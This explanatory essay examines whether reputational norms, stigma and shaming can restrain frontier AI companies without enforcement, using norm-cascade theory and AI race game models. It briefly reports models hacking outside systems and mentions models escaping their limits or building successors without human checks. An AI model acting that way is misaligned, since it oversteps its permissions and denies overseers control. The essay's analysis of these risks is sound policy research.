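# Can reputational norms restrain reckless frontier AI development without enforcement?

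## What would it mean for norms alone to restrain AI developers?

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. Norms shape most of social life, and scholars of international politics have long argued over how far they also shape the conduct of states, which have no government above them. A similar question arises for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because laws written for these systems are few and recent, and many of the companies' safety promises are backed only by their reputations. If a company breaks such a promise, the disapproval of its rivals, staff and customers may or may not harm it enough to matter.

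### Norms, stigma and taboos

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists smoking in public without asking permission among the habits that became unacceptable surprisingly fast. If a dinner guest lights a cigarette at the table in a friend's flat, the guest breaks no law but does break a norm, because everyone else in the room expects people not to smoke there and expects the others to disapprove. If the host stops inviting the smoker, that is a reputational sanction, a loss that comes from people with no authority to compel anyone. The smoker loses company, while others might lose staff, customers, allies or esteem. If acquaintances start to hold the habit against the guest in matters unrelated to cigarettes, smoking has acquired a stigma, a mark of disgrace on a practice or on those who engage in it. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking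 it, as most guests would hardly consider smoking over a newborn's cot.

Enforcement, by contrast, means penalties from a body with authority to compel, such as a court, a regulator or a treaty organisation. An inspector who fines a restaurant for letting customers smoke is enforcing a rule, whatever the inspector thinks of the owner.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and observe that people recognise a breach by the disapproval or stigma that follows. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, adds that people follow a norm because they prefer to conform as long as they believe that others will conform and will approve of conforming. Tooth-brushing is therefore only a habit, since people do it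 whether or not their neighbours do. On this account, a company that keeps a safety norm only because it expects its rivals to keep it has little reason to continue once it stops expecting that.

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) borrows from sociology an account of stigma with four components: a label, a stereotype attached to the label, a separation of "them" from "us", and finally a loss of status and discrimination. A label doesn't always lead to the rest. Adler-Nissen's example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries and even affects how much aid they get, without necessarily making any of them outcasts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, similarly grades AI companies on safety. In July 2026 it gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from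 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On Adler-Nissen's account, a failing grade is a label, and whether it becomes a stigma depends on whether anyone then treats the company worse.

### Three meanings of "without enforcement"

Norms and laws are not opposites. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, class laws as one kind of explicit norm, the kind that people have put into words. What varies is what happens to someone who breaks the rule, and "without enforcement" can mean any of these:

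- There is no law at all. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody announced a mechanism for enforcing it. An older example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Risse and Sikkink, in *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, recall that the delegates understood it as a statement of principles and not as a binding treaty.
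- There is a law or treaty, but it carries no penalties. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States to pursue complete nuclear disarmament, as Tannenwald notes in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005). All five still have nuclear weapons, and no court has punished them for it.
- There are penalties, but only peers and the public impose them. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, give the name "outcasting" to the practice of denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership, and they trace it back to medieval Iceland.

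The cases in the sections that follow include all three, and each comes with the sense that applies to it.

Hathaway and Shapiro would object to part of this vocabulary, because they count outcasting as a form of law enforcement. In a summary on the law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), they point to the World Trade Organization, which has no police. If the WTO's dispute process finds that a member broke the trade rules, the injured state may withhold trade benefits in proportion to the harm. They argue that this kind of exclusion can move a state as much as physical force can. They may be right, but under the narrower definition above, a boycott of an AI company is a reputational sanction however much it hurts. The WTO is a borderline case, since an official body authorises the penalty and a state carries it out. It also has a procedure for settling whether anyone broke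 a rule before the punishment begins, which critics of AI companies mostly lack.

### Who builds frontier AI, and what counts as reckless

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few organisations can afford that work. The signatories of the White House accord make up much of the American field, although Nvidia mainly makes the chips that the others use. DeepSeek is the best known of a handful of Chinese developers, and the French company Mistral is one of the few European ones. The American and Chinese governments each want their own companies to win. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. The Chinese government has had a national plan for leading the field since 2017.

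A fair way to see what people in the industry mean by "reckless" is to look at what the companies have promised and turn it round. Many of them have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the company will apply as its models reach dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. The policies set out how a company will test its models for severe risks, and how it will limit those risks through information security, safeguards on release and internal accountability. The matching reckless practices would be:

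- training a model, or putting it to use, without adequate safeguards;
- protecting the model's weights poorly (the weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model);
- concealing incidents in which a model did harm or escaped its limits;
- letting AI systems build their own successors without human checks.

The last of these sounds less remote than it used to. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement reporting that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

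The companies have not settled what "adequate" means in that list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading American developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. If a framework has no threshold, it is hard for an outsider to prove that a company has broken it.

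### Use, development and disclosure

Norms about AI can apply to how people use a model, how a company develops it, or what the company discloses about it. A norm of one kind may be strong where the others are weak. For example, Tannenwald describes a taboo on being the first to use nuclear weapons, but there is hardly any norm about developing them. The taboo has never stopped the nuclear powers from owning these weapons, improving them and preparing to use them.

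Breaches of the disclosure norm can be easy to spot. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, which Fortune (2025) described as an apparent break with industry standards. Researchers at rival companies noticed at once. Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish a system card, which shows how the developer evaluated a model for safety. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless", as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported. This criticism was a mild reputational sanction from peers, and it was possible because anyone could see that the system card was missing. Concealed incidents are harder to sanction because outsiders don't know there is anything to disclose.

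Use falls somewhere in between. Millions of people may use a released model, and some will notice if it misbehaves, but outsiders can struggle to tell which model they are using. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Google updated Deep Think, its mode for hard problems, in 2026. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with documentation suggesting that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

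Development is the hardest to see. Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from a continent away, but a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are doing, and a company can run the finished model on its own premises without telling anyone. Outsiders tend to learn about development late and from leaks. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball notes that the newspaper had seen company emails. Without them, rivals and customers could hardly have held the ignored warnings against OpenAI. This is a serious problem for relying on reputation, because two of the worst practices listed above, poorly protected weights and unchecked automated research, are development practices.

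### A test for restraint

Showing that a norm exists is easier than showing that it restrains anyone. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how actors justify their conduct. The United States would not have needed to explain why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. Google's answers about Deep Think are evidence of the same kind, because a company that felt no expectation to evaluate new models would have had no reason to say that the old evaluations applied. But the United States kept its mines despite recognising the norm, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink measure a norm's existence separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

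Later sections therefore apply a stricter test to the evidence. A norm restrains an actor only if the actor gave up something it wanted and would otherwise have taken. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, apply a similar idea to treaties. They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have behaved without it, and shallow if it changes little. If a country would have charged a 40 per cent tariff without a treaty and the treaty caps tariffs at 38 per cent, the treaty's depth is only two percentage points, even if the country always complies.

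They illustrate the danger of ignoring depth with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any damage, so she counts the wrong notes in her own district and in a district that made no cuts. The counts are equally low, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but she has missed that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom sign ones they expect to break. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so their compliance records deserve at least as much suspicion. A company can keep an excellent record by promising not to release a model it had no plans to release.

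A norm can appear to work when restraint was in the actor's interest anyway. Realists in international relations, who explain what states do by power and interest, see the nuclear taboo as hard to distinguish from ordinary prudence. A norm can also appear to work when violations stay hidden. A clean record may mean that everybody complied or that nobody looked, and when development happens inside a company, the second is always a real possibility.

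To avoid the first trap, we have to estimate what would have happened without the norm. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when the parties signed as a baseline, or projecting the earlier trend forward, and they admit that both methods are crude. For AI companies, better evidence would be an internal plan that managers dropped, or a rival outside the norm that went ahead. The test can also underestimate the strongest norms, because if a taboo keeps anyone from ever proposing the forbidden act, there will be no abandoned plan to find.

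### The optimistic and the sceptical positions

Optimists can argue that even well-informed people have badly underestimated norms before. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Tannenwald recounts how protest movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb instead helped build a taboo on its use, despite persistent opposition from the American government. She finds evidence that the taboo induced restraint even where deterrence did not operate. Optimists can add that conditions in frontier AI seem to favor norms. One hypothesis in the research on norms is that cooperative norms emerge in close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and the frontier companies are few and watch each other closely. They also depend on researchers who have opinions about safety and could work elsewhere. If a few leading companies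 adopted a norm, each new adopter might make it harder for the rest to stay out, a process scholars call a norm cascade.

Sceptics think that norms work best where little is at stake. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain from agreeing to cut tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating, and as the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The agreement holds only if the cheater loses at least as much from the punishment, a return to high tariffs, as it gained by cheating. In their example, a cut of 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment to support it, and even permanent punishment can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent. Real restraint at the AI frontier would be a deep cut, because the reward for breaking the norm while others keep it would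 be very large sums and national power. Sceptics think norms are already failing in this way, citing Axios' account of the July 2026 safety grades, in which the largest companies had weakened key commitments even as their models grew more powerful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, holds that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race can reduce the risks. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it addresses its request to the American government.

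## How does a norm spread, and how does stigma change behaviour?

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, a successful norm has a three-stage life cycle. A few people promote it, then adoption cascades, and finally everyone takes it for granted. Many norms never get past the first stage.

### From promoters to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink call people who promote new norms "norm entrepreneurs". One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to campaign for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to keeping captured medics as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. It is hard to explain the motives of norm entrepreneurs without reference to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea. They also need an organisation to work from,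 which in Dunant's case became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Some break existing norms on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

A norm's promoters first try to win over a critical mass of governments. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states and say it seldom comes earlier. After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states to give women the vote, and then some 48 more did so in the twenty years after 1930. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries acted without any such pressure. The ban on land mines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

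Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country that had never owned any. South Africa's support counted because of the country's moral standing under Nelson Mandela. By the first criterion, a start-up that can't afford to train a frontier model adds little by pledging not to train dangerous ones.

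A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the mine ban did even though the United States refused to sign it. Partial support is less reassuring for AI. A mine ban that most countries observe saves lives even if one great power stays out, whereas a single company that loses control of a model could cause the harm its rivals held back to avoid.

After the tipping point, governments adopt a norm because others have. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, so foreign approval helps it stay in power. Governments also want to show that they belong, and leaders like others to think well of them. Companies have no voters, so for them the first motive would have to work through staff, customers and investors.

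In the last stage of a norm's spread, people stop discussing it. For example, few people now debate whether women should vote. Professional training does much to bring norms to this stage, because it teaches doctors or soldiers what to value as well as what to do.

Finnemore and Sikkink also collect hypotheses about which norms get this far. Clear and specific norms seem to do better than vague ones, and so do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to victim is short. This might explain why the campaigns for women's suffrage and against slavery succeeded while the temperance campaign, which many of the same people organised, didn't. Norms against reckless AI development start at a disadvantage because the chain from a poorly secured data centre to a victim is long. Campaigners against land mines could also show photographs of the injured, whereas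 the worst outcomes of reckless AI development haven't happened yet.

### Five companies and one missing link

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why norms tip when they do, but sociology already offered part of an explanation. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assumes that each person joins in once enough others have acted for the benefits of joining to exceed the costs. The number of others required is that person's threshold. Teachers without tenure, for example, probably have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

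Suppose five AI companies are each considering whether to let outside inspectors check their security before they train a larger model. Company A will do it even if nobody else does, so its threshold is 0. B will act once one other company has acted, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A goes first, which is enough for B, and the two of them are enough for C. D and then E follow, so all five let inspectors in.

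If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, A still acts, but no other company is willing to be second.

Let F(n) be the number of companies whose threshold is n or lower. If n companies have acted, F(n) will have acted after the next round, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the first case, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(5) = 5. In the second case, F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one company has acted.

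Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, where the same small change reduces a riot of 100 to one person breaking a window. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens" in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. So it is risky to infer what people want from what they do as a group. If four AI companies refuse inspectors, they may all be indifferent to safety, or three of them may be waiting for a second company to move. If all five accept, they don't necessarily all believe in inspections, since E joined only when it would have been alone in refusing.

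The example also shows that pressure would do the most good if concentrated on one company. In the stalled case, if anything pushes one of the four remaining companies to act, even E, the most reluctant, the count reaches two and the other three follow. A campaign that spread its efforts evenly and lowered every threshold a little, but left them all above 1, would have no visible effect.

The simple model treats all companies as equal, but a real company may care only about what its closest competitor does. The model also doesn't let companies drop out. If they can, the first case is fragile. Once A leaves, E sees only three others and leaves too, followed by D, C and then B.

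### Hidden opinions

Thresholds are hard to observe, partly because people who expect disapproval for an opinion profess a different one in public. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Others who privately share the opinion see only what people say in public, conclude that they are alone, and keep quiet too. When a few people speak up, those with the lowest thresholds learn that they are not alone and join them, which emboldens the next group. The change looks sudden, although few people have changed their minds. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

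The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, from whom Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade", applied similar reasoning to norms. A norm can be much weaker than it looks if many of the people who follow it privately dislike it. *The dynamics of costly social norms* (Jindani and Young, 2023) recounts that Alexander Hamilton was morally opposed to duelling but fought his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in New Jersey in 1804 because he feared public discredit. His participation would have made support for duelling look stronger than it was.

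An engineer who thinks a company is moving too fast may likewise keep quiet because colleagues seem content, though they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at least showed their worried colleagues how many others shared the worry. But people can fake approval of a safety norm as easily as they can hide it. If managers have been praising safety commitments that they privately consider a nuisance, other companies may quickly follow the first one to drop a commitment openly.

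### How large a minority does it take?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small, determined group can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. If the names matched, both players earned money, and otherwise both paid a penalty. Although players saw only their own and their partner's choices and didn't know how large the group was, every group soon settled on one name.

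The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different name. In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the population, and the old name persisted. By the final round, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one trial, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

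Earlier estimates of the critical mass had ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn against treating their figure of 25 per cent as universal. Their players had no emotional attachment to the old name, although simulations suggested that a built-in preference for it would raise the figure only slightly.

The difference in payoffs is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI companies. Nobody in the naming game could gain by choosing differently from everyone else, whereas a company may gain a great deal by racing ahead while its rivals hold back. A committed quarter of the industry therefore can't expect the rest to follow. The experiment probably applies better to staff within a company, who mostly want to agree with their colleagues about what counts as acceptable work.

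### What the stigmatised do

A group puts pressure on holdouts, but those it stigmatises also choose how to respond. Adler-Nissen distinguishes three responses and illustrates each with a state.

West Germany accepted its stigma after the Second World War. Its leaders sought the approval of the countries that had condemned it, tied it into Western institutions and, after some delay, confronted the Nazi past in public. By 2007, Germany had come to be seen as a normal country. When the Polish prime minister argued that year that Poland deserved more votes in the European Union because of its war dead, other members criticised Poland for living in the past. Acceptance of this kind strengthens the norm, though here it took decades.

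Austria rejected the stigma that the other fourteen EU members tried to attach to it in 2000, when Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party joined its government. The fourteen froze bilateral relations, and at a summit in Portugal the leaders skipped the usual group photograph because some of them didn't want to stand beside the Austrian chancellor. Austria insisted that it shared Europe's democratic values and that the other governments were overriding a democratic election. Smaller members such as Denmark began to sympathise, and Austria threatened to veto the admission of new members. After seven months the fourteen lifted the sanctions, on the advice of a committee that found the measures had strengthened the Freedom Party, which was still in government.

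The United States imposed an embargo on Cuba in 1960 and pressed its allies to do the same. The Cuban government treated the stigma of exclusion as a source of pride and found friends elsewhere. Adler-Nissen argues that when this response succeeds, the accuser may come to look like the offender.

A state's response depends largely on whether it shares the norm and respects its accuser, and on its resources. A poor country may need foreign approval to recover from a war, while a very powerful one can ignore it. The same factors apply to companies. An AI developer facing criticism might publish the missing safety tests (acceptance), insist that its private tests were good enough (rejection), or advertise itself as the company that doesn't listen to alarmists. The last option is most attractive to a company with plenty of money and customers who dislike its critics, but even a small company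 can try it. *Counter-Stigmatization in the Digital Age* (2026) describes how a sex-tech start-up fought back, largely online, after a major technology trade show withdrew its innovation award.

Accusers can also fail to keep up the pressure. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines why diplomatic isolation and sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 didn't deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. One reason is that Russia turned the stigma back on its accusers. The other is that it was hard to keep a committed group of accusers together and to make the penalties severe enough.

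### When shaming backfires

Human rights researchers have tested public shaming on a larger scale. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) compared shaming campaigns with the conduct of governments in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After the publicity, governments reduced some abuses but continued or increased others. Campaigners target governments that are already behaving badly, so these statistics need careful interpretation. Snyder (2019) reviewed the field and found that the results were mixed and that cause and effect were hard to separate, concluding that social science offers "at best tenuous support" for an agenda based on shaming.

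The relationship between accuser and accused seems to explain some of the variation. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist, finds in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that criticism from allies works best but that allies are reluctant to offer it, while adversaries criticise freely and often provoke defiance. In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman explains that criticising a friend puts a valuable relationship at risk, so people assume that the critic means it, and the friend has something to lose by ignoring it. A rival risks little by criticising and may simply want to do damage, so the accused can win admirers at home by standing firm. When Western governments condemned a harsh anti-homosexuality bill that Ugandan legislators had introduced in 2009, and some suspended aid, the bill became a symbol of national sovereignty and the legislature passed it unanimously. This made the bill hard to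 oppose for President Museveni, who by all accounts had wanted something more moderate.

On this view, the people who criticised xAI over the missing safety report for Grok 4 were a weak source of criticism, because they worked for OpenAI and Anthropic and xAI could attribute their complaints to competition. The analogy with countries is imperfect because few people are as attached to their AI supplier as to their country, so a shamed company has less patriotic feeling to draw on, unless its critics are foreign.

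OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports research which found that human rights organisations achieved little by criticism alone, but that their criticism had a powerful effect on basic rights against physical abuse when domestic groups, other governments or international bodies added their own pressure. For an AI company, the equivalent added pressure would come from its own staff together with customers, investors or a friendly government.

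### How norms decay and dilute

Norms can also weaken after they spread. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that handshaking, an age-old custom, suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 arrived. A norm can also weaken less noticeably, when people keep its outward form but do less and less of what it originally required.

Jindani and Young explain when to expect a sudden collapse and when a gradual dilution. In their model, people can follow a norm to different degrees, and those who do less than others face disapproval. Leaving aside any disapproval of doing too much, the total burden of choosing action i is

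cᵢ + λ Σⱼ pⱼ ι(cⱼ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the cost of the action, pⱼ is the share of people who choose action j, ι is the disapproval for falling short by a given amount, and λ is how much people care about disapproval. Everyone picks the action with the smallest burden.

One of the paper's numerical examples can be applied to three AI companies. Full safety testing costs 2, light testing costs 1 and no testing costs nothing. Disapproval grows with the square of the shortfall, so a small shortfall draws little. All three companies start with full testing, and λ, the weight on disapproval, is 2. If one company switched to light testing, its burden (cost plus disapproval) would be 1 + 2 × ⅔ × 1, or about 2.3, because two-thirds of the industry would still be doing more. With no testing, its burden would be about 5.3. Full testing is the best choice because its burden is only 2.

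Now let λ fall to 1, perhaps because the public has lost interest. The burden of light testing drops to about 1.7, making it the best choice, while the burden of no testing is still 2.7. One company switches to light testing, and then a second. The third now compares itself with two rivals that test lightly, and its best choice is no testing. The others soon stop testing too. No company would have abandoned testing while both its rivals still tested in full, but light testing lowered the standard each was judged against.

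With different numbers, the decline can stop partway. In early nineteenth-century France, more than a third of duels killed someone. Later duellists returned to swords and agreed in advance to stop at first blood, and the death rate fell to about 2 per cent. Duelling survived in this form until around the end of the century.

If even a small shortfall attracts heavy disapproval, the model instead predicts that the norm will hold in full until people care much less about disapproval, and then collapse completely, as duelling did in Britain and foot-binding did in China.

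The dilution of duelling was welcome because duelling was a harmful norm, but diluting a norm of careful AI development would be harmful. Rivals notice at once if a company publishes no safety report, but a report that is somewhat thinner than the last one attracts little comment, and norms dilute under this condition. A bright line, such as a fixed list of tests that every report must contain, would make small shortfalls conspicuous, but such a norm may give little warning before it breaks.

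### Can norms keep up with AI?

Baronchelli (2023) argues in *Shaping New Norms for AI* that AI changes much faster than norms normally form, so there may not be enough time for a norm to spread. When norms emerge without any central authority, several candidates tend to compete, possibly for a long time, and then one of them, not necessarily the best, wins very quickly. Institutions such as universities and journals can act sooner, and several leading publishers ruled almost immediately that ChatGPT couldn't be an author. But rules made in a hurry tend to fit the technology of the day, and other institutions may copy the earliest rule or the one from the most prestigious institution.

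Baronchelli mostly considers how the public uses AI, where millions of people have to adjust to one another. A handful of developers who watch each other closely could settle on a norm much sooner. The land-mine campaign shows that even among governments, support for a norm can grow from a third to a large majority within months. Keeping a norm up to date is harder for developers than agreeing on one. Companies may still agree that they should test a model before release, even though the tests they chose for a chatbot reveal little about a system that can carry out AI research by itself.

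## When does a damaged reputation cost more than racing gains?

A company that is thinking of breaking a safety norm can compare what it would gain with what it stands to lose if anyone finds out. If it faces the choice only once, it complies when

pL ≥ G

where G is the gain from breaking the norm, L is the loss the company suffers if others find out, and p is the chance that they do. Suppose that skipping some safety tests would earn a company an extra $100 million. If outsiders are certain to notice, the prospect of losing $100 million through departing customers and staff is enough to deter it. If they would notice only one time in four, the loss has to be $400 million.

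The inequality fits ordinary norms better than taboos, because a company under a taboo wouldn't weigh the gains against the losses. It also doesn't specify where L comes from. In an industry with a few close rivals, part of L is the loss of the rivals' trust, because they may be holding back only as long as they expect the company to do the same.

### Trust between rivals

Game theorists study this kind of trust with a repeated game. In every round, two companies each choose between restraint and racing. Each earns R if both show restraint, or a smaller amount, P, if both race. A company that defects, by racing while the other holds back, earns T, which is more than R. Each company gives the next round a weight of d compared with this one, so if d is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

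Suppose that each company shows restraint until it sees the other defect, and then races for good. A defector gains T − R at once. With probability p the other company sees the defection, and from then on both earn P instead of R. The loss of R − P in the next round counts for d, the same loss a round later counts for d², and so on, and these weights add up to d/(1 − d). Restraint holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

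p × d/(1 − d) × (R − P) ≥ T − R

This is the one-off inequality again, with lost cooperation in the place of L. Solving it for d gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + p(R − P))

Suppose a company's payoff is 5 if it races while others show restraint (T), 3 if all show restraint (R) and 1 if all race (P). Let d be the weight it gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If companies always see each other's defections, d must be at least 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, for restraint to be the better choice. If they see only a quarter of defections, d must be at least 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. A company with a d of 0.9 would show restraint in both cases.

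The race might also end for good after any round, perhaps because somebody has won it. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, a d of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, because the next round counts only if it takes place. Companies would then have to see about 39 per cent of defections for restraint to survive, up from 11 per cent, so seeing a quarter would no longer be enough. A mistaken belief that the race is almost over does as much damage as a real deadline, because d depends on what the company expects.

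The chance that rivals detect a reckless practice, p, varies widely. Rivals noticed xAI's missing system card at once, but they may never learn that a company protects its model weights badly. Threatening to race permanently is also the harshest punishment available, and it hurts the company that carries it out. If a defector therefore expects to be forgiven, it has less to fear, and d would have to be higher than these figures suggest.

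### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a prize for finishing first, which the repeated game lacks. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

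Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

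Extra teams raise the danger because a team benefits from its precautions only if it wins. One of five equal teams will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking fewer precautions. Information about capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows the race is close cuts its precautions accordingly. When all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

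One exception is that adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Less enmity always lowers the risk. For two teams with public capabilities, halving enmity cuts it from 42 to about 23 per cent.

The information in this model is about the teams' capabilities, whereas p in the repeated game is about their behavior. Teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. The result is therefore a weak argument against publishing safety tests.

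### Copying whoever is winning

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked which behaviour spreads if developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. In each round, a team earns income from its current products and works either safely, at some cost, or unsafely, at s times the speed. The first team to finish also wins a large prize, but unsafe teams risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Some teams are always safe, some always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

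In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, safe development is better for the teams as a group when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only when the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 arises because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the teams would be better off if everyone worked safely, yet unsafe work takes over. The zone widens as more teams join.

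Outsiders in the model sometimes catch an unsafe team, which then loses its income for that round. In long races, where teams care more about regular income than about a distant prize, frequent detection makes unsafe work rare, although the teams can end up earning less as a group. In short races, detection changes little, even if a caught team also loses its income in every later round. This suggests that customer boycotts would do little in a short race, because they take away a company's income but leave the prize within reach. The model understates the case for safety because it includes only the developers' payoffs, not harm to the public.

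*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the same race. Two teams can agree to work safely, and either can refuse. Nobody punishes a team that refuses and takes its risks openly. If a team pledges and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that does the punishing also loses some speed. In short races, this arrangement produced the better outcome for the teams at every level of risk.

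That is the most encouraging result for voluntary commitments in this family of models, but it depends on a penalty that slows down whoever breaks the commitment. A damaged reputation slows a developer down only if it leads researchers to resign or a chip supplier to stop selling to it. A penalty imposed by an institution would often count as enforcement.

### What players do

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of this race in pairs. An unsafe choice always earned the player more in the current round and moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. A winner could lose everything, and the chance of this rose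 with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full payoffs, from which players' expected scores can be calculated. The average race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent.

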